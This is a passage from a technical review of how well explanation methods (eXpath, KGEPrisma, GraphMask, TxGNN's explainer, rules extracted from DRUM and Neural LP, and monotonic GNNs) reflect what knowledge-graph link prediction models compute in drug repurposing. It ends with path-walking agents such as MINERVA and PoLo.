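*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2025) combines fact removal with rules like those of AnyBURL. For each prediction, eXpath finds the paths of up to three links between the two entities and groups them by their sequence of relations. Each sequence becomes the body of a candidate rule. To test a candidate, eXpath takes stand-ins for the two entities and removes their facts that use the relations at either end of the path. It keeps the candidate only if the model's score falls, then computes the rule's confidence from the graph. Facts that appear in many confident rules score higher, and up to four of the highest-scoring facts form the explanation.

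To test this, Sun and colleagues chose 100 predictions that the model had ranked at or near the top. They deleted the facts in all 100 explanations, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. They did this for three embedding models on four graphs, none of them biomedical. With up to four facts per explanation, MRR fell by 66% on average for eXpath and by 59% for Kelpie. Allowing up to four facts instead of one made the drop in MRR larger in every case, by 88% on the two dense graphs and 41% on the two sparse ones. One would expect this difference if dense graphs hold more redundant facts.

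Some of the fall could come from the retraining itself. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) reported that accurate embedding models give divergent predictions for individual facts when only the random seed differs. The starting values of the vectors and the order of the training facts, among other factors, each caused a similar amount of instability. Sun and colleagues averaged their results over five runs for this reason. Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, because they tested predictions that were already near the top, which a retrained model is more likely to rank lower than higher even if nothing is deleted.

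The weakest explainer in the comparison gives a rough limit on how much Hits@1 falls by chance when a model is retrained. On FB15k, an older version of FB15k-237, deleting the single facts it chose lowered Hits@1 by only 3.5% for ComplEx, an embedding model related to DistMult. Chance therefore explains little of the 51% fall that eXpath achieved there. For TransE, another embedding model, the smallest fall on the same graph was 17% and eXpath's was 31%, so chance could explain much more. Retraining without deleting any facts would show how much.

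The test also checks the deleted facts more directly than the accompanying rules. eXpath only considers facts attached to one of the two entities in the prediction, so it never deletes the middle link of a three-link path. If a path runs from a drug to a gene, then to a second gene, and then to a disease, the displayed reason would include the link between the genes even though that link was never tested on its own.

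### Reasoning from similar cases

*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou et al., 2024) introduces KGEPrisma, a method that explains a prediction by looking at similar predictions, without retraining the model. It assumes that entities with similar vectors have similar surroundings in the graph. In the paper's example, a model predicts that SARS-CoV-2 enters cells through the ACE2 receptor. The explanation is that SARS-CoV-2 is related to SARS-CoV-1, both have a spike protein, and SARS-CoV-1 uses its spike protein to bind ACE2.

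For a drug-disease prediction, KGEPrisma would work as follows:

1. Find the known facts whose vectors are closest to those of the prediction, and keep the drug-disease pairs among them that are known treatments.
2. Replace the drug or the disease in each pair with a random entity to get false pairs.
3. List the patterns of entity types and relations around every pair, such as "the drug binds a gene".
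4. Fit a simple model, such as a set of decision trees, that separates the true pairs from the false ones by these patterns.
5. Show the most useful patterns with actual entities filled in.

Wehner and colleagues report that these explanations are more faithful than those of existing methods. But the procedure uses the embedding model's vectors only to determine which pairs count as similar and how much weight each pair gets. The labels "true" and "false" come from the graph, so the simple model learns what distinguishes real treatments from random pairs, regardless of how the embedding model scores them. The resulting pattern could be a real regularity of the graph that the embedding model did not learn. *LinkLogic (2024)* stays closer to the model, because it perturbs the queried fact and fits a regression to rank paths by their contribution to the prediction. The paper also notes that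 researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explainers of embedding models.

### Learning which links a GNN can do without

With a GNN, researchers can test a link without retraining, because the network uses the graph's links every time it computes the vectors. They can switch off the message passed along that link, run the network again and compare the scores. Testing every combination of links this way would take too many runs, so explainers learn a mask, which is a set of weights indicating whether to keep each link.

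GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each prediction. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) shows how this can go wrong on a toy task with a known right answer. The graph is a star of coloured links, and the model has to predict whether one colour, such as black, is more common than another, such as blue. A faithful explanation has to include all the black and blue links, because the model compares their counts. But a single black link is enough to produce the answer "more black than blue", so a search for the smallest sufficient set discards every other link. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

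GraphMask is designed to avoid this problem. It learns one function from many examples that decides whether to keep a link using only the information the GNN has at that point, not the final answer. In the results below, precision is the share of selected links that belong in the explanation, recall is the share of links belonging in the explanation that the method selected, and F1 combines the two.

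| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest removable set of links | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted separately to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The two versions of GraphMask differ only in whether they share one function across examples, so sharing it accounts for the improvement. GNNExplainer's explanations reproduced the right answer but left out five-sixths of what the model used. In medicine, this could mean that a model counts how many of a drug's targets are connected to a disease, while the explanation shows the pharmacologist only one of them.

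GraphMask also replaces a dropped message with a learned constant instead of deleting it. This keeps the number of messages the same, because a GNN can become unstable when entities have far fewer neighbours than they had in training. In the earlier example, the messages from the drug's two target genes were 2 and 4, averaging 3. Deleting the 4 would lower the average to 2, while replacing it with a constant of 3 gives 2.5.

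### TxGNN and its explainer

TxGNN trains first on all relation types in its graph and then only on drug-disease links. It mixes the vectors of similar diseases into the vector of a poorly connected disease. It measures similarity by counting shared neighbours, so two diseases that share 12 genes, 5 symptoms and 1 related disease, for example, have a similarity of 18. More similar diseases get more weight in the mixture.

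GraphMask is a post hoc explainer because it is trained after the predictor is finished, although Huang and colleagues call it a "self-explaining approach". For each link, a small network computes a weight between 0 and 1 from the messages of the two linked entities. If the weight is 0.5 or less, a learned constant replaces the link's message. The explainer is trained to drop as many links as possible while keeping the scores close to the original ones. Schlichtkrull's gate kept every link that had any effect on a prediction, which left too many for a readable medical explanation. TxGNN therefore uses a smoother gate that grades the links, and some links below the 0.5 threshold may still affect the score.

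The network that sets the weights does not take the queried drug and disease as input, so the mask is apparently the same for every query. In Schlichtkrull's language tasks, each example had its own graph, so one shared function could still produce a different mask each time, but TxGNN uses a single graph for all its predictions. The official software page, PyPI's *TxGNN*, supports this reading. The command that trains the explainer takes a relation such as "indication" but no drug or disease, and another command saves the weights to one file.

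If so, the link between NPR1 and congestive heart failure has the same weight whether a user asks about amyl nitrite or an unrelated drug. The explanations still differ between queries, because different paths connect each drug to each disease. But a high weight means that the link is useful for predicting treatments in general, not that it was important for the score in a particular query.

The mask also misses part of the calculation. TxGNN selects the diseases it borrows information from by counting shared neighbours directly in the graph, and switching off messages does not change that count. For a disease with no known drug, these other diseases supply most of its vector, so the links that led to their selection can determine the prediction and still have a low weight in the mask.

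### What the link-removal test supports

Huang and colleagues tested the mask by removing links and measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly the share of the model's highly ranked drug-disease pairs that are real treatments, averaged over all cut-off points.

| Links in use | Share of the graph | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Weight above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
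| Weight below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

The paper concludes that the explanations "accurately reflect TXGNN's internal reasoning". The test does show that the mask separates more useful links from less useful ones. The 14.9% of links with high weights preserve nearly all of the accuracy, and the loss of 0.004 is smaller than the variation between runs. This is partly a result of training, which rewarded the mask for preserving the scores. The fall to 0.628 when those links are removed is more informative, because it shows that the remaining links cannot replace them.

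The low-weight links may still contain considerable information. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of real treatments among the tested pairs. If the test used one false pair for every real one, as the training procedure seems to, chance would be 0.5. The low-weight links would then retain about a third of the model's advantage over chance (0.128 of 0.390).

The number of retained links is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Huang and colleagues describe the 14.9% as a share of the knowledge graph's links, and their method gives every link in the graph a weight. The graph has 8,063,026 links, so the retained set contains about 1.2 million, or roughly ten per entity. A clinician who asks about amyl nitrite sees a handful of them. Even if the percentage referred to the links around each drug-disease pair, the retained set could be far larger than what the clinician sees. For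 instance, if there were 100,000 links around a pair, 14,900 would be retained.

So the evidence supports the mask as a whole, but not each path that the clinician sees. To test the amyl nitrite path, one would replace the messages along its four links and recompute the score of 0.995, then repeat this with four other high-weight links near the drug or the disease. If the score fell only in the first case, the path would be important for this prediction. If it barely changed in either case, the path would be one of many that the model could do without. Clinicians in Huang and colleagues' pilot study judged predictions better when they had the paths, which is evidence that the paths are useful but doesn't show that they reflect how the model made its predictions.

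### Insertion, deletion and stability

Huang and colleagues also ran three standard tests on TxGNN's explainer. The insertion test measures accuracy with only the top K% of links, and the deletion test measures it after removing them. The stability test measures the correlation between the links' weights before and after random changes to the graph. The top-ranked links had a large effect in both the insertion and deletion tests, and the explainer was more stable than GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and the information bottleneck.

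Stability is desirable, but it is little evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that ranked links alphabetically would be very stable, yet its rankings would not reflect the model's reasons. TxGNN's explainer may have an advantage in stability because it learns one function for the whole graph, while GNNExplainer fits each prediction separately.

Insertion and deletion have a different weakness. They run the GNN on a graph with far fewer links than it had in training, so accuracy can fall because the input is unusual, even if the missing links held no important information. *RAW-Explainer (2025)* addresses this by training a second GNN on a graph with randomly removed links and using it to evaluate explanations. It also compares the two networks as more links are removed. A second network that handles missing links better would make the test fairer in one respect, but it has its own weights,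 so its results might show which links are informative for prediction in general rather than which links the original model used.

A high score on an insertion test means little unless it is compared with the score of a random mask. These tests measure whether predictions survive when only the selected parts of the input remain. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation? (2026)* made the comparison for GNNs on graphs with several types of entity. In one case, GNNExplainer scored 88.2% and a random mask scored 85.8%. With another GNN, the random mask did better, at 72.4% against 60.6%. Some explainers did better than random selection. In the first case, a gradient-based method scored 32.2% on whether predictions change when the selected entities are removed, compared with 3.8% for a random selection. For TxGNN, the useful comparison would be the accuracy with a random 14.9% of the links.

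*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains (2026)*, a survey, attributes the difficulty to the lack of known correct explanations outside artificial tasks, and calls evaluating faithfulness an unsolved problem. Schlichtkrull and colleagues could count the links that GNNExplainer missed in the star graph, but nobody has a list of the links that TxGNN should have used for amyl nitrite.

### How much of the black box remains

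Researchers can find out what affects a black-box graph model's prediction, so the term "black box" is too strong if it implies otherwise. Anyone with the trained TxGNN can replace the message on any link and see exactly how the score of 0.995 changes. They can also list the diseases whose information TxGNN used, with the weight of each. That list is readable and is part of the actual calculation. For a disease with no known drug, it may be a better starting point for an explanation than a path from the mask. Embedding models are harder to investigate because researchers must retrain them to see the influence of a fact, and retraining introduces random changes of its own.

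The general condition behind the score remains hidden. Under the maximum, the binding rule gives every drug that satisfies it a score of at least 0.25, so a pharmacologist can predict how the rule learner will treat the next such drug. The path from amyl nitrite to the disease doesn't allow this, because another drug that targets NPR1 would have the same path, but its score would also depend on all its other neighbours and on learned weights that have no labels. Certain GNNs with a restricted design are an exception, because one can extract rules from them that match their predictions exactly.

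This gap matters most to an auditor who needs to know what the model relies on. The survey suggests that laboratories treat an explanation as a hypothesis that experts can test. Researchers could test whether amyl nitrite's effect on NPR1 counteracts the water retention in this disorder, and the result would be useful even if the path did not influence the 0.995 score.

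## Do the rules read off a neural model say what it computes?

AnyBURL computes its scores from its rules, so a reader who sees the rules sees what the program used. Neural LP and DRUM first train a neural model and then extract rules from its learned weights, though the rules look just like AnyBURL's. In *DRUM*, Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) put both neural models in a "fully-interpretable category" because they predict from rules alone, without entity vectors. That description is right only if the extracted rules lead to the same predictions as the model.

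### Rules as matrix products

Both models store each relation as a matrix with one row and one column per entity. The matrix for "binds" has a 1 wherever the row's entity binds the column's entity, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the matrix for "associated" gives a new matrix, whose entry for a drug and a disease is the number of genes that link them. If salbutamol binds three genes and two of them are associated with asthma, the entry is 2. The body of a rule is therefore a product of matrices, and each entry counts the rule's groundings for one pair of entities.

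The model has to learn which products predict treatments. With 24 types of relation, as in Hetionet, there are 24³ = 13,824 possible bodies with three conditions. A few hundred known treatments are too few to fit a separate weight for each. The models therefore learn a weight for each relation at each step and multiply the weighted sums:

(Σ_k a_1k × M_k) × (Σ_k a_2k × M_k) × (Σ_k a_3k × M_k)

M_k is the matrix of relation k, and a_1k is that relation's weight at step 1. This formula has only 3 × 24 = 72 weights, but multiplying it out still gives all 13,824 matrix products, each multiplied by the weights of its three relations. In a two-step model, if "binds" has weight 0.6 at step 1 and "associated" has weight 0.5 at step 2, the binding rule gets weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

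DRUM also includes reversed relations. It adds a relation that links every entity to itself so that a three-step model can use shorter rules. To extract rules, one multiplies the weights along each sequence of relations and lists the sequences with the highest products. Sadeghian and colleagues call this product the rule's confidence, but it is a learned weight, whereas AMIE's confidence is a share of cases.

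### How wrong rules inherit weight from right ones

A model that learns a separate weight for each relation at each step can give weight to rules that make no sense. Suppose a graph records which genes each drug makes more or less active, and which genes are too active or not active enough in each disease. Two sensible rules are that X may treat Y if X lowers a gene that is too active in Y, and that X may treat Y if X raises a gene that is not active enough in Y. To learn both, the model needs weight on "lowers" and "raises" at step 1, and on "too active in" and "not active enough in" at step 2. If all four weights are 0.5, each sensible rule gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule that X may treat Y if X lowers a gene that is already not active enough in Y also gets 0.25, even though such a drug would push the gene further from its normal level.

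Sadeghian and colleagues prove that whenever a single product of this kind gives two rules high weights, one can get from one rule to the other by swapping one condition at a time, through rules that all weigh at least as much as the lower-weighted of the two. So if the only two correct rules have three conditions each and share none, giving both high weights also gives high weights to at least two wrong rules. Neural LP has this problem for rules of the maximum length. On a graph of family relations, two of its three highest-weighted rules for "son" were wrong, including one by which every brother of a person is also that person's son.

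To fix this, DRUM adds up several such products, each with its own weights. In the gene example, one product could hold "lowers" and "too active in", while another holds "raises" and "not active enough in", and the mismatched combinations would get a weight of zero. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that with enough products the model can represent any set of rules without adding unrelated ones. Their proof uses one product per rule, but their experiments used three or four products in all. With that few products, a model that needs twenty rules for "treats" may still mix them.

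The remedy seems to help in practice. Two computer science students read down lists of rules from DRUM and Neural LP, without knowing which system had produced which list, and counted the correct rules before the first one that looked wrong. The counts for DRUM and Neural LP were ten and three for "sister", five and two for "father", and six each for "uncle". On UMLS, a small graph of 135 biomedical concepts, using four products instead of one raised DRUM's MRR from 0.77 to 0.80 when rules could have up to three conditions.

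The students judged whether the rules were true of families, so they tested plausibility and not faithfulness.

### A formal test

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, test whether a set of rules is sound, meaning it derives only facts that the model predicts, and complete, meaning it derives all of them. Both conditions must hold for every possible graph, not just the training graph.

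Their example is a model that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts only flu for Alice. Someone might explain the prediction with the rule that a patient has a disease if they have a symptom that indicates it. This rule derives flu, but it also derives tuberculosis, so it is unsound. If no extracted rule derived flu, the set of rules would be incomplete and the prediction would have no explanation.

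Wang and colleagues call rules faithful if they are both sound and complete. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, in which faithfulness comes in degrees, so "exact" is a clearer name for such rules. Exact rules must agree with the model on every graph. This requirement addresses much of Rudin's worry that an explanation can match a model's outputs for the wrong reason, because such a match depends on correlations that some graphs lack.

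### When one gene is not enough

The binding rule shows how a neural rule learner can fail this test. Suppose it has a weight of 0.3, as above, and the model predicts a treatment when the score is higher than 0.5. A drug and a disease with one linking gene score 0.3, so the model predicts nothing. With two linking genes the matrix entry is 2, the score is 0.6, and the model predicts a treatment. The user sees this:

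treats(X,Y) if binds(X,G) and associated(G,Y), with weight 0.3

For the pair with one gene, the rule derives a treatment that the model does not predict, so it is unsound. One could hide all rules whose weight is below the threshold of 0.5. The remaining rules would then be sound, but no rule would explain the prediction for the pair with two genes. An exact rule has to include the count:

treats(X,Y) if binds(X,G) and associated(G,Y) and binds(X,H) and associated(H,Y) and G ≠ H

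Without the last condition, G and H could be the same gene, and one gene would be enough.

The model gives higher scores to drugs with many recorded targets and diseases with many recorded genes, which may be the ones that researchers have studied most. A pharmacologist who reads the shorter rule would instead think that a single shared gene decides the prediction. Within a single AnyBURL rule, the number of shared genes does not affect the score, because the rule contributes the same confidence whether one gene or six satisfy it.

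Wang and colleagues prove that DRUM's score for a pair is always the sum, over all rules, of the rule's weight times its number of groundings. If a pair has two groundings of a binding rule with weight 0.3 and one grounding of a similarity rule with weight 0.2, its score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, and the binding rule accounts for 75% of it. DRUM's scores can therefore be broken down exactly by rule, and the breakdown is short if few rules apply. The usual display is misleading because it leaves out the number of groundings.

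A rule's displayed weight can also be too low. A two-step model can represent a rule with one condition in two ways, because the step from an entity to itself can come before or after the real step. If these two versions have weights of 0.2 and 0.15, the model uses their sum, 0.35, but DRUM's extraction procedure reports only the larger, 0.2.

### How much the usual rules miss

Neural LP fails the same test. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) showed in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* that the rules extracted from it can derive facts that the model does not predict and miss facts that it does. They object that papers on such models often judge the rules by looking at them and claim without justification that the rules "explain" the model.

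Soundness is easy to obtain for both models by keeping only rules whose weight exceeds the prediction threshold, because a single grounding of such a rule is then enough for the model to make the same prediction. Completeness is harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues prove that for some DRUM models no set of ordinary rules is exact, since ordinary rules cannot count.

They also trained DRUM on twelve benchmark graphs of general knowledge, kept the sound rules and checked how many of the model's predictions those rules could derive. At four different thresholds, the rules derived at most 7% of the predictions, and in several cases none, so reading every sound rule would still leave more than 90% of the predictions unexplained. The remaining predictions presumably come from weak groundings that exceed the threshold only in combination.

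Rules with counting can close the gap, at a price. With weights of 0.3 for the binding rule and 0.2 for the similarity rule, the score exceeds 0.5 in three minimal cases:

- two linking genes (0.6)
- one linking gene and two similar drugs that treat the disease (0.7)
- three similar drugs that treat the disease (0.6)

Each case needs its own rule. If 20 patterns have some weight, and each can have zero, one or two groundings, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations to check. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that produces an exact set of such rules for any DRUM model, but they say it can be too slow in practice.

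Wang and colleagues therefore also offer a procedure that requires less computation but works for one fixed graph. It takes each predicted fact, counts the paths between its two entities and writes a rule with those counts. These rules are sound for the model on every graph and derive all its predictions on the given one. The procedure took less than three minutes on each benchmark. It may be enough for a drug repurposing project that uses a single version of Hetionet. However, they concede that the rules can have so many conditions that people may find them hard to interpret.

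### Changing the model instead of the rules

The alternative is to train a model that cannot count, and Wang and colleagues built two such versions of DRUM by replacing sums with maxima. SMDRUM takes the strongest path within each of DRUM's products and adds the results. Two linking genes then give a score of 0.3, the same as one, but the binding rule in one product can still combine with a similarity rule in another. MMDRUM also takes the maximum across the products, so every prediction rests on one rule whose weight exceeds the threshold. Listing those rules describes the model exactly.

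MMDRUM cannot learn a rule that requires two separate paths between the same entities, such as "X may treat Y if X binds a gene associated with Y and also resembles a drug that treats Y". The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the four versions of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Neural LP | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 50.8 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
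| WN18RR | 23.3 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family relations | 93.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM scored ten points lower than DRUM on WN18RR and about one point lower on FB15k-237. On NELL-995, a graph of facts gathered from the web, almost all of the gap came from one of the four versions, where MMDRUM scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. MMDRUM did better than DRUM on family relations, where its ten highest-weighted rules were ones a person would write, for example that a brother of someone's uncle is also their uncle. SMDRUM's additional rules on that graph were mostly irrelevant and suggested overfitting.

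Tena Cucala and colleagues had already modified Neural LP so that its rules are always exact, and found that the modified version performed comparably to the original on several benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the models that this method applies to as significantly restricted.

### When a GNN is equivalent to rules

Ordinary rules are monotonic, meaning that adding facts to the graph never cancels a prediction. If a drug satisfies the binding rule, it still does after new facts are added, because the path through the gene is still there. A GNN can be equivalent to a set of ordinary rules only if it is monotonic too, which most GNNs are not.

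Negative weights and averaging, both common in GNNs, violate this condition. Negative weights let a new link lower a score, and averaging lets a new link dilute the effect of existing ones.

Researchers at Oxford introduced GNNs without these ingredients at ICLR in 2022. The networks take the maximum over an entity's neighbours, use no negative weights, and meet some further conditions on how they transform and threshold values. Tena Cucala (2024) explains that one can extract an equivalent set of rules from any trained network of this kind, and that a standard rule engine can then give a step-by-step proof of each prediction. Taking the maximum makes this possible because only the neighbour with the largest value matters at each position of a vector, so a finite number of neighbours is enough to account for the result. The rules are tree-like, starting from an entity and branching out to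 its neighbours and their neighbours. A later version allows sums instead of maxima, and its rules need conditions such as G ≠ H to count neighbours.

These early networks represent each pair of entities as a unit and can predict a link only for pairs that already share a fact in the graph. This limits their use in drug repurposing, where most drugs and diseases of interest have no direct link.

### High accuracy without a single sound rule

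R-GCN is one of the most popular GNNs for knowledge graphs, and its standard training allows negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested whether it learns rules when the data largely follow them. They extended the datasets WN18RR and FB15k-237 with facts implied by simple rules such as "if R(X,Y) then S(X,Y)", and trained R-GCN to predict such facts. They then repeated the training, setting every negative weight to zero after each step.

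| Graph and added rules | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no negative weights | Added rules that are sound, standard | Added rules that are sound, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, many facts from simple rules | 99.66% | 99.67% | 0% | 98% |
| WN18RR, symmetric relations | 98.95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| FB15k-237, simple rules | 92.21% | 97.47% | 0% | 54% |
| FB15k-237, symmetric relations | 94.03% | 98.11% | 0% | 91% |

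The standard network had no sound rules of any kind in any experiment. Morris and colleagues proved this by constructing counterexamples. Suppose the facts in a rule's body put a score 3 points above the threshold, and each link of some other type subtracts 0.01. Adding 301 links of that type brings the score below the threshold, although the rule still applies. They found such a type of link, or a chain of links with the same effect, for every relation in every standard network.

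The counterexamples may be graphs that never occur in practice, so the network may still follow the rule on all realistic data, as its accuracy of 99.66% suggests. Morris and colleagues list less strict definitions of soundness as future work. Still, some entities in biomedical graphs have hundreds of links, and a pharmacologist could not assume that the network would apply a familiar rule to them. The analysis also uses a simplified R-GCN, which sums messages without dividing by the number of neighbours and does not use DistMult for its final score.

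### What the scoring function adds

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the theory to GNNs that compute a vector for each entity and then score pairs of vectors. TxGNN uses this design, which lets a model score a drug and a disease that have no direct link.

The scoring function must also be monotonic. DistMult meets this condition if all relation weights are zero or positive, because raising any number in a non-negative entity vector then never lowers the score. The related functions RESCAL and TuckER can meet it in the same way, but TransE, RotatE and ComplEx cannot. TransE, for example, scores a fact by how close the drug's vector plus the relation's vector comes to the disease's vector. If these vectors are the single numbers 1, 1 and 3, the distance is 1. Raising the drug's number to 2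 reduces the distance to 0, but raising it to 4 increases the distance to 2.

For networks that take the maximum over neighbours and use a monotonic scoring function, Morris and colleagues prove that an equivalent set of rules always exists. But these rules have an odd form. The binding rule can be sound for such a network only if a broader rule is sound as well, such as

treats(X,Y) if binds(X,G) and associated(H,Y)

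The broader rule requires that the drug binds some gene and that some gene has a role in the disease, but not that they are the same gene. The genes can differ because the network computes the drug's vector from the drug's surroundings and the disease's vector from the disease's surroundings, and the scoring function uses only these two vectors. In the experiments, every entity also started with the same vector, so nothing recorded which gene a message came from. On a medical graph, the broader rule would apply to almost any drug and any disease, so a useful network of this kind could not have learned the binding rule as a sufficient reason for a prediction.

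TxGNN gives each entity its own starting vector, which could carry a gene's identity to both ends of the path. The rules for a monotonic network with such vectors would probably name particular genes, as in "X binds ADRB2 and ADRB2 has a role in Y". They would resemble AnyBURL's narrow rules, and there could be as many of them.

A rule can be sound, meaning that it correctly describes the model, and still be useless as knowledge about the world. For example, with a neural network called NAM as the scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on one benchmark were sound, because the network predicted nearly everything.

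### Why averaging is harder to describe

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies GNNs that average over neighbours. Morris and Horrocks removed negative weights so that only averaging could break monotonicity.

Such a network can predict that an entity has a property if at least half of its neighbours do. For example, it might label a drug anti-inflammatory if at least half of its target genes take part in inflammation. A drug with one such gene out of two gets the label, but loses it if researchers discover a third target that plays no part in inflammation. Morris and Horrocks show that first-order logic, which is much more expressive than ordinary rules, cannot express this condition, so some of these networks have no equivalent set of rules in either language.

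Monotonic rules can still be sound for an averaging network, but they are not very informative. Suppose it is a sound rule that a drug is anti-inflammatory if it binds at least one gene with a role in inflammation. If a drug that satisfies this rule also binds a thousand genes with no known role in anything, the rule still applies, so the network must still predict the label. Yet the average over the 1,001 genes is almost the same as if none of them had a role in inflammation, and adding more genes makes the difference as small as one likes. The network must therefore give the label to any drug that binds a gene, whether or not that gene has a role in inflammation, provided the network accepts scores exactly at the threshold.

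In experiments, averaging networks without negative weights reached 100% accuracy on the graph with symmetric relations, but had fewer than one sound monotonic rule on average. On WN18RRv1, a version of WN18RR, they had none. Some of the sound rules on other graphs were absurd. On a dataset about universities, one network had learned that everything is a publication, and on a version of FB15k-237 the networks had an average of 29 rules with no conditions. Test accuracy had not revealed these absurd rules, which an auditor would want to know about.

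Morris and Horrocks also show how to explain any single prediction of such a network with a sound rule. The rule describes everything within reach of the entity, including upper limits such as "has at most two links of this type", since further links could dilute the average. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, and trying simpler rules first reduced this to 11. In a graph as dense as Hetionet, a description of everything within two steps could have thousands of conditions.

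### The price of monotonicity

All three studies used the same benchmarks to compare ordinary networks with versions that have no negative weights. The table shows the percentage of candidate facts that each network classified correctly. Only the max networks use DistMult.

| Network | FB237v1 | WN18RRv1 | NELLv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, ordinary | 68.4 | 94.0 | 60.4 |
| Sum, no negative weights | 75.0 | 95.2 | 91.9 |
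| Max, ordinary | 55.6 | 89.8 | 57.7 |
| Max, no negative weights | 81.9 | 91.5 | 65.5 |
| Mean, ordinary | 68.7 | 93.7 | 75.2 |
| Mean, no negative weights | 71.8 | 95.5 | 93.4 |

The restriction improved accuracy in every comparison, which is surprising because it only removes options from the model. Better thresholds may explain part of the improvement. On FB237v1, the ordinary max network accepted 97% of the true facts, but only 53% of the facts it accepted were true, so its threshold was far too low for the test data. The area under the precision-recall curve does not depend on a threshold, and on the validation data it fell from 0.96 to 0.69 when Morris and colleagues removed the negative weights. They suggest that the ordinary networks overfit. Alternatively, the ordinary networks may rank facts better, while the restricted ones have better thresholds. Drug repurposing depends on ranking,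 so the restriction could hurt performance there more than one would expect from the table.

Ruling out negative weights also lowers accuracy when the data contain exceptions. Morris and colleagues added facts to WN18RR using both ordinary rules and rules of the form "if R(X,Y), and Y has no link of type S, then T(X,Y)". A medical equivalent would be that a drug may treat a disease unless another fact rules it out. Without negative weights, the accuracy of sum networks fell from 89.0% to 66.9%. Morris and Horrocks found a drop from 86.2% to 71.6% for averaging networks in the same kind of test. An intermediate version of the sum network set weights to zero only until more than half of its outputs were monotonic. It reached 69.6% accuracy and recovered 30% of the ordinary rules, compared with 52% for the fully monotonic network.

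### Biomedical models under the same test

TxGNN does not meet the conditions for exact rules. It averages messages, and its random starting vectors and ordinary training allow negative numbers throughout. The theorems also don't cover its borrowing from similar diseases. Other biomedical GNNs probably don't meet the conditions either, since Morris and Horrocks describe averaging as the usual default, and networks can have negative weights unless their developers deliberately exclude them. The GNN studies used networks trained on dictionary-like graphs, general facts and university data, so it is unknown how much the restrictions would reduce performance on a graph like Hetionet or PrimeKG.

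Some rule learners therefore lack exact rules, while some GNNs have them. The sound rules of DRUM, a rule learner, derived less than 7% of its predictions, whereas a GNN with maxima and no negative weights has an equivalent set of rules. AnyBURL's printed rules are also slightly unsound, because they omit its requirement that different variables stand for different entities. Adding the missing G ≠ H would correct AnyBURL's rules, but DRUM's would need every relevant combination of counts.

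A model can have an equivalent set of rules in theory without anyone having listed them. For their max networks, Morris and colleagues checked candidate rules with one or two conditions, and on the benchmark with the most relations they checked only those with one. They say the full set could be listed in principle. Such a search would miss the four-condition rule for amyl nitrite. A developer who built a monotonic version of TxGNN could therefore guarantee that its predictions follow from rules and still be unable to show a clinician all of them.

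## Do path-walking agents follow the rules they are given?

Extracting rules from a trained network is hard, so some developers write down the patterns they want first, then train a path-walking agent with an extra reward for walks that match them. Whether the rules influence the agent's walks depends on how the reward works.

### How MINERVA learns to walk

*Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) introduced the agent MINERVA. PoLo and MARS, the two agents with rules discussed below, are built on it. Given a query such as (salbutamol, treats, ?), the agent starts at salbutamol. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every link out of the current entity, and the agent takes one of them or stays where it is. The network computes these probabilities from learned vectors for the links, the queried relation and the walk so far. After a fixed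 number of steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has reached a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes the steps of rewarded walks more likely.

Das and colleagues also add a reverse copy of every link to the graph, so that the agent can go back after a wrong turn. Reverse links also let it go from a disease to the other drugs that treat it.

MINERVA searches for the most probable walks and ranks each answer by the probability of the walk that leads to it. If the agent goes from salbutamol to ADRB2 with probability 0.5, and from there to asthma with probability 0.4, asthma's score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

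Das and colleagues write that the walks "automatically form an interpretable provenance" for the predictions, which is true in the sense that the walk and its probabilities account for the whole score. But the walk doesn't show why the step to ADRB2 had a probability of 0.5 and a step to another gene 0.01. The agent could have learned that ADRB2 matters in asthma, or that entities with many links are good places to go.

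### A bonus for matching a rule

PoLo, which Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, adds rules to MINERVA's reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right) + λ × (score of the rule that the walk matches)

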